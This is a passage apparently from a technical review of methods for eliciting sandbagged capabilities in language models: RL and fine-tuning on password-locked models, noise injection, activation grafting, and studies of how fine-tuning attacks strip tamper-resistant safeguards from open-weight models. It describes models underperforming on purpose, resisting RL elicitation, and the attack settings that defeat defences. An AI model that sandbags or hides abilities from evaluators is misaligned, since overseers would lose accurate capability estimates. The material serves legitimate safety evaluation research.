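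The random choice in the second step affects what the model learns. If at least 10% of the answers are correct, all 64 that are kept can be correct. If 1% are correct, a round yields about six correct answers, and about 58 wrong ones fill the remaining places. Correct answers are then ten times as common in the training data as in the model's output, so the model can improve, and the next round starts from a higher success rate. If none are correct, the model trains on 64 of its own wrong answers.

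Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from comparisons instead. The model writes two answers to the same problem, and if one is correct ($y^+$) and the other wrong ($y^-$), training reduces the loss

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to problem $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a fixed reference copy of the model, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the correct answer becomes more likely, relative to the reference copy, than the wrong one. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference. Greenblatt and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1.

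In the ordinary DPO runs, the original locked model wrote all the answers and served as the reference throughout. In iterated DPO, the current model writes a new pair of answers for every problem in each round, and the reference is the model from the start of that round. Like expert iteration, iterated DPO can build on its own progress, because an improved model writes better answers to compare in the next round.

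An RL budget has to count the answers that the model writes and the evaluator grades, as well as the training that follows:

| Method | Answers sampled and graded | Examples used for training |
|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration | 50 rounds × 640 = 32,000 | 50 × 64 = 3,200 answers |
| DPO and iterated DPO | 12 rounds × 1,100 problems × 2 = 26,400 | At most 13,200 pairs |

Dividing the last column by the batch size gives the number of updates in one pass through the data. For DPO, the number of pairs is usually well below the maximum, because the researchers dropped every pair with equal scores. If the model solves each problem with the same probability $p$, the share of usable pairs is $2p(1-p)$. In a round of 1,100 pairs, a success rate of 10% leaves 198 usable pairs, 1% leaves about 22, and 0.1% leaves about two.

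Some of the set-up took trial and error. Greenblatt and colleagues tried keeping 16, 64 or 256 answers per round of expert iteration and found that 64 worked best for the same amount of computing. For DPO they tried three learning rates and chose the best, because its results depended on the learning rate in ways they could not easily predict. They also tried PPO, a standard RL algorithm, but had difficulty getting it to work. An evaluator who had tried only PPO might have concluded that the models had no hidden capabilities. Each RL run took about three hours on one H100 processor, compared with one hour for SFT, so the extra attempts needed little computing at this scale.

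### Where RL succeeded and where it stalled

Expert iteration and iterated DPO recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and code critiques. They did not do so on mathematics when the locked model had learned to imitate Pythia-1B, which is so poor at competition problems that its imitator almost never wrote a correct solution. Greenblatt and colleagues also locked models to imitate a source of random text, and RL could not find good behaviour to reinforce there either. (One of these models did rise above chance after a single round of DPO. The researchers found this very surprising and suspect the same spurious effect that they saw when they trained locked models on weak answers.)

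The failure on mathematics is the most useful of these results for an evaluator, because the same kind of locked model recovered most of its mathematical ability after SFT on a single GPT-4 solution. The ability was present, but RL failed to recover it because the model did not produce the examples needed for RL to work. A developer with only the RL result would have wrongly reported that the model lacked the ability.

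The quality of the grading can also limit a run. The researchers tried giving partial credit, which for programming meant asking GPT-3.5 Turbo to rate each solution from 1 to 5. This made training slightly faster at first, but performance later fell because the highest-rated solutions were not always correct. Training for longer with an imperfect grader can therefore lower the score the evaluator cares about.

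These experiments may also make RL look more reliable than it would be on a real model. The weak model had learned from strong answers, and although it imitated them badly, that training left some correct answers for RL to reinforce. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that a model with a naturally hidden ability might not produce any correct answers.

### How many answers an evaluator would have to sample

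Suppose every answer has the same independent chance $p$ of being correct. An evaluator who samples $N$ answers can expect $Np$ correct ones, and the chance of seeing none at all is

$$P(\text{none}) = (1-p)^N \approx e^{-Np}.$$

For the 32,000 answers of an expert-iteration run, this gives:

| Success rate | Expected correct answers | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 32 | Practically zero |
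| 1 in 10,000 | 3.2 | 4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.32 | 73% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.032 | 97% |

A hundredfold drop in $p$, the probability that a sampled answer is correct, can turn near-certain success into probable failure. An evaluator who wants a 95% chance of at least one correct answer needs about $3/p$ samples. If $p$ is one in a million, that means three million samples, or 94 times the size of this run.

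The calculation assumes that the success rate stays the same until the first success, and the mathematics of RL makes this a reasonable starting point. A basic RL update adds the learning rate times the following quantity to the weights:

$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (r_i - \bar r)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i|x_i).$$

The gradient in the sum is the direction that makes answer $y_i$ more likely, $r_i$ is the reward for that answer, and $\bar r$ is the average reward. If every answer is wrong, every reward is zero, and so is $g$. A higher learning rate doesn't help, because it only scales $g$. More steps help only by producing new samples, and the model's behavior doesn't change until one of them is correct.

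DPO without partial credit stops in the same way, since every pair is a tie and drops out. Expert iteration is a partial exception because it still trains on 64 wrong answers. A higher learning rate therefore moves the weights farther, but grading doesn't affect the direction. That movement could loosen a lock by accident, as training on weak answers sometimes did, or it could damage the model, so an evaluator can't rely on it.

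Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied reinforcement learning (RL) on an artificial task of finding paths through graphs, where the starting model never produced a correct answer to the hard problems. They tried methods that reward partial progress, encourage varied answers, or identify more precisely which parts of an answer deserve credit, but none of these worked. When they mixed easier problems into the training set, without changing the RL algorithm, the model eventually solved the hard problems too.

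Evaluators can try this with few resources, but the model must also be underperforming on the easier problems. Taylor and colleagues' blue team trained Oak on easier problems where it was not underperforming. Even if a model succeeds on the hard task after training on easier problems, it may have learned the task during that training rather than already having been able to do it.

An evaluator could also sample widely until a correct answer turns up, then leave the RL loop and fine-tune on that answer alone. In expert iteration, a lone success is one example among 64, and the rest are wrong. In the SFT experiments, a single correct demonstration repeated hundreds of times was often enough. Greenblatt and colleagues did not test combining sampling with SFT in this way, but the idea follows naturally from their two sets of results.

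All these calculations treat success as random, but Jang, Falck and colleagues showed in *Exploration Hacking* (April 2026) that training can make models resist RL elicitation. SFT on example answers, however, quickly recovered the suppressed abilities.

### Help from weaker supervisors

An evaluator without correct demonstrations usually has some mediocre ones. SFT on mediocre answers alone tends to stall below the ceiling, as it did with Llama-7B's answers. But it can give RL a better starting point. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on a few answers from Pythia-7B, which is stronger than the Pythia-1B the models had been imitating, and then applied RL. The combination often reached high correctness in fewer steps than RL alone.

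The researchers found that the switch from SFT to RL should come earlier than the validation score (the score on held-out problems) would suggest. They do not explain why, but a plausible reason is that the validation score counts how often the model's single most likely answer is correct, while RL draws on a range of answers and needs a few good ones among them. Longer imitation of Pythia-7B may narrow that range. An evaluator should save several checkpoints from the SFT stage and start RL from more than one, because the checkpoint with the highest score may be the wrong choice.

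Greenblatt and colleagues looked for a point during SFT when training had unlocked the model but had not yet taught it to copy the demonstrator's mistakes. Stopping there could make RL unnecessary. The score rose above its final level only in mathematics with Llama-7B's answers as demonstrations, and the gain was small. The researchers also made a harder test model with two passwords, one for strong answers and one for answers of intermediate quality. This model matched the intermediate demonstrator faster and more closely, and the temporary gain was even smaller. A model that already knows how to perform at a mediocre level can match mediocre demonstrations without revealing stronger abilities.

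Researchers who study weak supervision in general are more hopeful. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels outperforms the weaker model. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes the leading explanation, which is that fine-tuning makes concepts from the strong model's original training more prominent, so weak labels bring out latent knowledge instead of teaching new abilities. Earlier experiments found some improvement even when the strong model's internal representations stayed fixed, and more when all the weights could change. The paper analyses how weak-to-strong generalisation could arise in small two-layer networks that learn to estimate rewards.

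Researchers usually hope that a strong model will find it easier to be right than to reproduce a weak supervisor's errors. That explanation fits an honest model better than one that underperforms on purpose. A password-locked model has already been trained to reproduce a weak model's errors on thousands of problems, which may be part of why the runs on Llama-7B's answers stalled.

Other proposals ask the weak supervisor for less. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), the weaker model only comments on the stronger one's work, and does not have to supply a correct answer or even judge which answer is better. For each problem, *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* prescribes four steps:

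1. The strong model writes a group of answers.
2. The weak model writes a critique of each one.
3. A frozen copy of the strong model reads the critique and acts as the teacher.
4. The strong model, which does not see the critique, trains to behave as the teacher does.

If the critiques help, the model should eventually do as well without them. This may not work for elicitation, because the teacher is the suspect model itself with a critique added to its prompt. If the model underperforms under every prompt the evaluator tries, it may also underperform when it reads a critique, leaving the student nothing better to copy.

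An evaluator can run RL without knowing which answers are correct. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) lists rewards based on majority votes among the model's answers, rewards based on the model's certainty, and even random rewards. None of these looks promising for finding a hidden ability. A locked model's majority answer is probably the weak one, so rewarding agreement would strengthen the behaviour the evaluator wants to remove.

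### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They call this malicious fine-tuning, and it relied mainly on RL with the same software that OpenAI uses to train its reasoning models. They would compare the result with OpenAI's "High" capability level, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

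The researchers first used RL to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell to nearly zero. For biology, they then trained it to answer questions with the help of a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden string. They used a separate benchmark to decide when to stop training and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

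In biology, the training raised scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had added training data aimed at that weakness. It beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of the internal biology tests and scored lower on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the High level.

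In cybersecurity, the improvement on the professional challenges was small enough to be noise. No model completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints. The researchers also tried SFT on successful solutions by a precursor of o3 and several ways of using more attempts per problem, but none of these methods added more than four percentage points. They attribute most failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and stopping too early, which extensive earlier training had already reduced as far as it could.

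They also estimated what repeated attempts alone would achieve. Attempts by the same model tend to fail in the same way, so they modelled the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries as $1-(1-p)^{k^\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ accounts for the correlation and equals 1 if the attempts are independent. Using this formula, they estimated that solving 75% of the professional challenges would take 367 attempts. The same correction could matter for RL elicitation. If $\alpha$ were 0.8, for example, 32,000 attempts at one problem would be equivalent to only about 4,000 independent ones.

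Wallace and colleagues simulate an attacker who has skilled staff, strong RL infrastructure and "7 figures USD in GPU hours", but cannot build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. At an assumed price of two dollars an hour, a million dollars buys 500,000 GPU-hours, whereas each of Greenblatt and colleagues' RL runs used three GPU-hours. Wallace and colleagues do not report the cost, learning rate, number of steps or batch size of their own runs. Readers can tell that the effort was large, but can't work out how far training could have moved the weights or how many answers the model sampled on the tasks it kept failing.

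The researchers list reasons they may not have reached the model's maximum capability. Their training dataset was small and covered the relevant skills unevenly, their tools were basic, and further training on documents that OpenAI had filtered out might have added knowledge that RL could not. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) likewise describes the cybersecurity results as probable lower bounds. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group still concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in either field, which contributed to the decision to release it.

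Underestimating the fine-tuned model by a few points would matter to different degrees in cybersecurity and biology. The model scored only three percentage points below o3 on the professional hacking challenges, so slightly better elicitation might have put it ahead. But OpenAI considered o3 to be well below the High level in cybersecurity, which leaves more room for error. The margin in biology is harder to judge, because OpenAI was already treating a more recent system, ChatGPT Agent, as High.

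METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the method before the release. Seven of its 17 recommendations concerned elicitation, and OpenAI, by its own count, carried out five of those seven. They included training on biology data closer to the test that seemed most likely to decide the outcome, and reporting how many failures were refusals. METR remained concerned that OpenAI had not published the scores that would count as High, although the company said it had set its biology thresholds internally in advance. OpenAI had also limited the review to improvements it could make within 14 business days using data it could obtain, so METR could not recommend a search that needed more time.

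## Can methods that do not train the weights find what fine-tuning misses?

If fine-tuning fails to elicit an ability, a different kind of method could help an evaluator decide whether the model lacks it. The alternatives to training act on the prompt, the weights, or the activations, which are the numbers each layer of a model computes and passes to the next. These methods have no learning rate or step count, but the evaluator still has to decide how far to search.

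| What the evaluator does | Access needed | What takes the place of the training budget |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the prompt, or writes the first words of the answer | Sending text | Prompts tried, worked examples in each |
| Adds random noise to the weights | Changing the weights without reading them | Noise levels and random seeds |
| Switches off parts of the model during a run | Reading and changing activations | Questions used to choose the parts, number of parts |
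| Overwrites activations with values from runs where the model did its best | Reading and changing activations | Pairs of runs compared, layers changed |
| Calculates a change to the activations from correct answers | The same, plus gradients | Questions with known answers |

### When a prompt beats a training run

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, tried several of these methods and fine-tuning on the same models. Four models had instructions to underperform in their prompts. Two versions of Mistral had a password lock, and two more were circuit-broken, which means that extra training on top of the lock scrambles their activations whenever the password is missing. The scores are percentages of correct answers, on MMLU for the first four models:

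| Model | Prefill | Five examples in prompt | Noise | LoRA | Full SFT | Trained heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B, instructed | 31 | 16 | 33 | 65 | 68 | 71 |
| Qwen3-32B, instructed | 68 | 73 | 56 | 57 | 64 | 70 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, instructed | 42 | 51 | 46 | 60 | 62 | 64 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, instructed | 28 | 20 | 41 | 74 | – | 77 |
| Mistral base, locked | 57 | 58 | 16 | 39 | 28 | 52 |
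| Mistral instruct, locked | 50 | 51 | 16 | 21 | 18 | 52 |
| Mistral base, circuit-broken | 61 | 27 | 0 | 55 | 58 | 57 |
| Mistral instruct, circuit-broken | 25 | 28 | 0 | 34 | 29 | 39 |

Prefill means writing the opening of the model's reply, here a phrase that commits it to giving the correct answer. The last column shows the researchers' own method, which acts on attention heads. These are the components that move information between positions in the text. The researchers recorded every head's output on 400 questions, both when the model was trying and when it was underperforming. They linked heads whose outputs varied together, sorted the heads into groups, and picked the heads that lost the most links within their group when the model underperformed.

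Switching off the chosen heads at the last token of the prompt, with no training, raised Mistral-24B from 24% to 53% and Qwen3-32B from 27% to 65%. Switching off random heads had almost no effect. The version in the table also trains a few parameters for each chosen head, on the same demonstrations as SFT. It does not change the original weights, but it is closer to a very small fine-tuning run than to an alternative to fine-tuning.

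The comparison with SFT depends on how good the SFT runs were. Niyigaba and colleagues tuned every method's settings on 400 held-out MMLU questions, but they do not report the learning rates or step counts, and the main SFT runs on the instructed models used only four demonstrations. On Qwen3-32B, full SFT results had a standard deviation of 19 points across five runs. With sixteen demonstrations, the standard deviation fell to 2 points and the average rose to 74%, above the 71% for trained heads. On Mistral-24B, trained heads stayed ahead at sixteen demonstrations, by 73% to 68%. So the small data budget explains the advantage of trained heads on Qwen3-32B but not on Mistral-24B.

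The two password-locked rows are harder to reconcile with earlier results, because full SFT reached 28% and 18%, while Greenblatt and colleagues had restored most of the hidden performance with very few demonstrations. The choice of examples may explain the difference. Niyigaba and colleagues drew all demonstrations from MMLU. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) tested locked models from the same release on WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. If the lock covers only WMDP, training on MMLU answers gives the model little to correct, as happened to the blue team with Oak. The five-example prompt also used MMLU questions, but these change the model's input whether or not it would have answered them correctly.

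Whatever the reason, an evaluator who saw these scores would know that the SFT run had fallen short, but not how high the model could score. If a simple prompt outscores the fine-tuned model, the fine-tuning budget or the data was inadequate. Trying a few prompts takes so little effort that it makes sense to do it before concluding from any failed run that the model lacks a capability.

### Adding noise to the weights

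*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) proposed a search that needs no demonstrations. Random changes to the weights should make an honest model worse, but in a sandbagging model they may disrupt the underperformance before they destroy the ability, so the score goes up. The researchers tested about 500 altered copies of every model, using 100 noise levels with five random seeds each, and divided each model's best score by its score without noise.

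The first results looked strong. Models trying their best had ratios between 1.00 and 1.14, roughly what chance would produce if you picked the best-scoring of many copies. Models told to underperform had ratios from 1.2 to 10.3. Mistral Large, given a note saying it would not be deployed if it did too well, went from 67% to 100% on 30 school mathematics problems.

The ratio can mislead, though. A score cannot exceed 100%, so the model with a ratio of 10.3 must have started below 10%, even though most of the questions had four options and guessing would score about 25% on those. The model was avoiding the right answers, so noise that made its choices random would have more than doubled its score. This doesn't explain the gains on the mathematics problems, where guessing doesn't help.

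Noise worked less well in later tests. After their auditing game, Taylor and colleagues tried it on Cedar and Oak, the two locked models. The average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where they performed well, compared with about 2 for models that had only been told to underperform. They judged the method unreliable and too computationally demanding for long tasks, which need many runs at each noise level. In Le and colleagues' tests on eleven password-locked models, noise recovered between 0 and 3% of the hidden performance. Niyigaba and colleagues found that noise helped three of their four instructed models, but the locked models still performed far worse than they did with a simple prompt.

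Noise therefore seems to work mainly against instructions in the prompt. Tice and colleagues expected weaker results on harder tasks, where noise may damage the ability as easily as whatever hides it. If a model doesn't improve under noise, that is very weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

### Overwriting activations

Reference-grafting, the method that Le and colleagues test, is more targeted. It has four steps.

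1. The evaluator runs the model on about 40 questions twice, once in a condition where it answers honestly and once where it underperforms, and records the activations at the end of each prompt.
2. At each layer, the evaluator subtracts the average underperforming activation from the average honest one. The difference gives a direction, $v$.
3. A search picks up to five layers where changing the activations brings the model's answers closest to its honest ones.
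4. On new questions, the evaluator lets the model run in its underperforming condition and overwrites how far its activations lie along $v$ at those layers.

If $h$ is the activation, $v$ has length 1, and $t^*$ is the average honest position along $v$, the change is

$$h \;\mapsto\; h - (h^\top v)\,v + t^* v.$$

The same $t^*$ goes in for every question, so the edit carries no information about any particular answer. Le and colleagues measured the share of the gap between underperforming and honest scores that it closed:

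| Test models | Grafting | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven password-locked models, 1.5 to 32 billion weights, multiple choice | 94–101% | 90–103% |
| Three locked models that other researchers had released | 99%, 94%, 44% | – |
| Three locked programming models | 92–105% | – |
| One locked general model, programming | 39% | – |
| Three models trained by RL to fail when the prompt mentions an evaluation | 95–101% | – |
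| Five models with instructions to underperform | 24–100% | – |
| Their own circuit-broken model | −11% | At most 19% |

The method needed fewer than forty pairs. On two of the models, a direction fitted on two pairs recovered 97% of the gap, and a direction fitted on five pairs recovered all of it.

The size of the edit mattered more. In one model, accuracy stayed at the locked level until the activations had moved about 60% of the way to the honest value, then rose steeply. An evaluator who moved them half as far as needed would have seen no improvement, much as fine-tuning with too low a learning rate can miss a capability. Changing more layers didn't necessarily help. On Llama-3-8B, grafting at five chosen layers recovered the whole gap, but grafting at every layer in the upper two thirds of the model recovered only 45%.

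Le and colleagues claim that grafting matches fine-tuning, but the comparison is fair only if they fine-tuned well. They report how they trained the locks (three epochs at a learning rate of 0.0002, on 160 to 240 questions), but not the learning rate, steps or number of demonstrations for the fine-tuning they compared with grafting. This omission makes little difference to the result for the eleven locked models, because fine-tuning came close to the ceiling on nearly all of them and better settings could not have put it far ahead. However, we can't compare the resources the two methods needed without knowing whether fine-tuning took ten examples or several hundred.

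The missing fine-tuning settings are a problem for the circuit-broken model. Fine-tuning recovered at most 19%, possibly because the run was too short or the learning rate was poor. Niyigaba and colleagues got 58% correct with full supervised fine-tuning, but on a different model, a circuit-broken Mistral.

### Where grafting reaches its limit

The circuit-broken model still had the ability, since its accuracy with the password was within four percentage points of the original model's. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) offers an explanation for why grafting still fails. In an ordinary lock, early layers produce a signal to underperform, and a later layer uses it to determine the answer. An edit between these layers removes the signal before it affects the answer. Editing a single layer recovered at least 70% of the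 gap, the paper's threshold for success, in 28 of 33 runs on prompted, fine-tuned and RL-trained models, but in none of 15 runs on circuit-broken ones. Circuit-breaking trains every layer in a wide band to rewrite the activations, so the later layers undo the edit.

Scoring can also hide the failure. On a circuit-broken model released by other researchers, grafting seemed to recover 89% of the gap when Le and colleagues compared only the probabilities of the answer letters. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and coherent answers accounted for just 35%. Evaluators therefore can't rely on answer-letter probabilities to determine whether a model can write an exploit.

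Tan and colleagues did unlock their circuit-broken models another way, by storing what the attention heads compute from the password and replaying it on prompts without the password. This unlocked the models fully, and a wrong password in the same format worked equally well. They prove that replaying a string this way gives the same answers as putting it in the prompt, so an auditor who could only send text would also have unlocked these models by trying a string in that format. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained their models on decoy passwords to prevent wrong passwords from working. Tan's newer locks resist some edits to the activations, but they are easier to open with a lucky guess than Greenblatt's.

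### Does agreement make a negative result stronger?

Suppose fine-tuning and a second method each miss a hidden ability in 20% of cases. If they fail independently, both miss it in only 4% of cases. If they fail on the same models, the figure stays at 20% and the second method adds nothing.

The experiments can't show whether fine-tuning and methods that don't train the weights tend to fail on the same models, because most of them used the same few kinds of locked model, and both methods succeeded on most of those. Grafting and fine-tuning both failed on Le and colleagues' circuit-broken model, which suggests that some failures coincide. On the locked Mistral models, however, prompts succeeded where the SFT runs did not.

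Grafting faces a more basic obstacle because it needs runs in which the model answers honestly. In the password-locked experiments, the password produced those runs. An evaluator whose model fails under every prompt has no honest runs and can't compute the direction. An evaluator who does have some has already seen the ability. When Le and colleagues estimated the direction without the password, grafting recovered about 28% of the gap.

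Niyigaba and colleagues used prefill as a stand-in for the honest condition in the locked models. They could do this because prefill had already partly broken the lock. On the base model, prefill alone scored 57%, more than the 52% that the trained heads reached.

An evaluator might instead collect the honest runs on a harmless task. Le and colleagues found that a direction fitted on school science also worked on hazardous biology when one lock covered both. But a model like Oak, which underperformed only on hacking exercises, would show no contrast between honest and underperforming runs on the harmless task. The direction also depends on how the model came to underperform. A direction fitted on prompted sandbagging recovered almost no performance in a model locked by fine-tuning.

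In *Activation Flow*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) use correct answers instead of honest runs. For each of 40 multiple-choice questions, they set a target in which the correct option clearly outranks the others. They then calculate one vector that moves all 40 towards their targets when added to the activations at a single layer. Average accuracy over six locked models rose from 5% to 85%, compared with 88% for LoRA fine-tuning and 92% for the honest models. The method also opened two locks on which a graft from honest runs had failed, so even closely related methods can fail on different locks.

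However, the method needs a set of questions with known answers, as SFT does, and the tests covered only multiple-choice questions. Finding nothing with a second method therefore adds little confidence, unless the evaluator has shown on a positive control that the method can find abilities their fine-tuning run misses.

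## Does a longer run or a higher learning rate change the result?

The experiments on locked models mostly used learning rates and step counts that had already worked. To find out how much a result depends on the budget, researchers have to vary only the budget. Most researchers who have done so work on open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. They test whether a developer's safeguards survive an attacker's fine-tuning, which depends on how long the attacker trains and at what learning rate.

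These experiments often measure a model's willingness to comply with harmful requests rather than its knowledge of how to do so. A model may know how to attack a computer network but refuse to explain it, or it may agree to explain and get the details wrong. Because refusals can hide an ability from an evaluator, OpenAI trained them out of gpt-oss before testing its skills. But the number of training steps needed to remove refusals is a poor guide to the number needed to bring out an ability that is hidden for some other reason.

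The usual harmfulness scores reflect both willingness and ability. In StrongREJECT, a common one, a judge model rates each answer from 0 to 1 by how useful it would be to someone with a harmful aim. A refusal scores zero, and a vague or implausible answer scores low. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned open models of different sizes on harmful data. Afterwards, Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 and Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 0.84. The two refused about equally often, but the smaller model's answers were less specific and less convincing.

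### Safeguards built for a limited attacker

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) claimed in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* to have built safeguards that fine-tuning could not easily remove. Their four-step method is called TAR, for tampering attack resistance.

1. The developer gives the model an ordinary safeguard, either refusal training or unlearning (training meant to remove particular knowledge).
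2. The training program simulates an attack by fine-tuning the safeguarded model for several steps on harmful data.
3. It measures how well the safeguard held in the attacked version.
4. It adjusts the weights from before the attack so that the safeguard would have held better, while a second term in the loss preserves the model's ordinary abilities. Then it simulates another attack.

For the third step, Tamirisa and colleagues compared two ways of resisting the attacker. The first was to maximize the attacker's training loss. The loss exploded during the first few steps of the simulated attack but was low again at later steps, so the safeguard would have passed a test that ended after those first few steps. They chose instead to make the model's predictions as uncertain as possible, which resisted the attack throughout the simulation.

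Developers have to set a limit on both the attack they simulate and the real attack they plan for. Tamirisa and colleagues assume an attacker with "reasonable compute limits", and give fine-tuning for 500 steps as an example. They also assume that no attacker will use a significant fraction of the original training compute, since anyone with that much could train their own model. The range of budgets between 500 steps and a significant fraction of the original training is enormous.

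"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tested a safeguard called TAR against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks that differed in learning rate, schedule, batch size and optimiser. Some tests measured the model's knowledge, using the WMDP questions on hazardous subjects, and others measured its willingness to comply with harmful requests that it should refuse. On the knowledge tests, TAR resisted the attacks far better than 12 earlier safeguards.

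The main result for knowledge is an average over the attacks, which can hide a single successful attack. Suppose 25 attacks leave a model guessing on four-option questions, at 25%, and one attack restores its score to 60%. The average is about 26%, yet anyone who finds the right settings can recover the knowledge. The team had also improved TAR in response to some of these attacks, because they added any attack they found that broke an intermediate version. This is a sensible way to develop a defence, but it makes the final test less independent.

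*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-examined TAR and another defence, RepNoise, which pushes a model's activations on harmful inputs towards random noise. According to *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026), the re-evaluation overturned conclusions from the original tests of both defences with only small changes to the attack, such as a different random seed, training program, learning-rate schedule, prompt template or dataset. An attacker can make any of these changes without training for longer. If a new random seed can reverse a result, one run is not enough to show what an attacker can achieve within the budget.

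### The same attack, continued for three epochs

Zloczower and colleagues asked what happens when an attacker keeps going after a defence has withstood the attack its developers had in mind. They borrowed the idea from research on adversarial examples, where a standard check is to double the number of attack steps. Their experiment measures willingness. They built six defences that a developer applies before releasing the weights.

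| Defence | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Vaccine | Trains the model to refuse while disturbing its activations |
| VAA | Trains safe behaviour while disturbing the weights, with extra attention to the examples the model handles worst |
| SAM-unlearning | Trains the model away from harmful answers in a way that should survive small changes to the weights |
| Booster | Simulates one step of harmful training and penalises the progress it makes |
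| CTRAP | Simulates one step of harmful training, then trains the resulting model to answer ordinary dialogue with an error message |
| SDD | Trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text |

CTRAP and SDD are meant to make harmful training ruin the model's general abilities, leaving the attacker with a useless model. The other four are meant to stop the model from learning the harmful behaviour at all. In each case the developer prepares for a particular kind of attacker, such as one who takes a single step or moves the weights only slightly, but a real attacker can exceed those limits once the model is released.

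The researchers applied each defence to four open chat models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B. They then used LoRA to fine-tune every defended model, and an undefended copy of each, on the same 9,000 harmful examples. Each run lasted three epochs, or 3,375 steps with a batch size of eight. They fine-tuned each model at peak learning rates of 0.00001, 0.00003 and 0.0001, for a total of 72 defended runs and 12 undefended ones. They saved 21 checkpoints in each run and scored them on 1,000 held-out harmful requests and 600 multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and reasoning.

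All 72 defended models were more harmful at the end of the run than at release, with an average rise of 0.372 on the scale from 0 to 1. That count includes very small rises, the smallest being 0.022. The results for Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate are more informative, because by the end of the run it made almost no difference which defence a model had, or whether it had one. The six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528.

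Other models fared differently. These four runs are all at the highest learning rate:

| Run | Harmfulness | General capability, release to end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451 to 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574 to 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 to 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 to 0.378 |

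VAA on Zephyr is the exception to the general pattern, and it resisted the attack at all three learning rates. But the defended model scored only 0.425 on the capability questions before the attack, compared with 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr, so some of its apparent resistance may reflect lower capability. Zloczower and colleagues also point out that three epochs is itself a fixed budget, so they can't say whether VAA would resist a longer attack.

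The attack did overcome VAA on Qwen3, but the attacker gained little because the final model scored about as well as random guessing on four-option questions. Its harmfulness had also fallen by a third from its peak, so testing only the final weights would have underestimated how harmful the attack could make the model.

In most defended runs, harmfulness began to climb within the first epoch, over the same range of training as in the undefended model, although the paper's title suggests safeguards that hold for a while and then wear away. An evaluator who ran a full epoch of 1,125 steps would have caught much of the problem, but one who stopped after a few dozen steps would have seen little of it, partly because the learning rate was still close to zero.

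Each run used a single random seed. This matters little for the overall pattern, which recurs across four models and six defences, but it makes any one curve uncertain, especially since Qi and colleagues had found that changing the seed could overturn a conclusion. The gap of 0.013 on Llama-3.1 is too small to rank the defences by. The experiment also used only one harmful dataset, and the researchers had adapted SAM-unlearning, which was originally meant to remove biological knowledge. None of the six defences takes RepNoise's approach of trying to remove harmful information from the activations, so the experiment doesn't show how long such a defence would hold.

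### An early checkpoint is not a short run

All 21 checkpoints in a run share one schedule, in which the learning rate rises from zero over 337 steps and then falls back to zero along a cosine curve by step 3,375. An attacker with only 104 steps would plan a schedule for 104 steps and reach the peak learning rate much sooner, so the experiment doesn't test 21 separate budgets.

The summed learning rate shows how much this matters. If the warm-up lasts $W$ steps and rises in a straight line to a peak of $\eta$, the sum up to step $s$ during the warm-up is about

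$$\frac{\eta s^2}{2W}.$$

A complete run of $s$ steps, with its own short warm-up and its own cosine decay, has a sum of about $\eta s/2$. The two are equal when $s = W$. Before that point, a checkpoint has had less training than a complete run of the same length. After it, the checkpoint has had more, until the two meet again at the end of the long run. For a peak of 0.0001, the numbers are roughly these:

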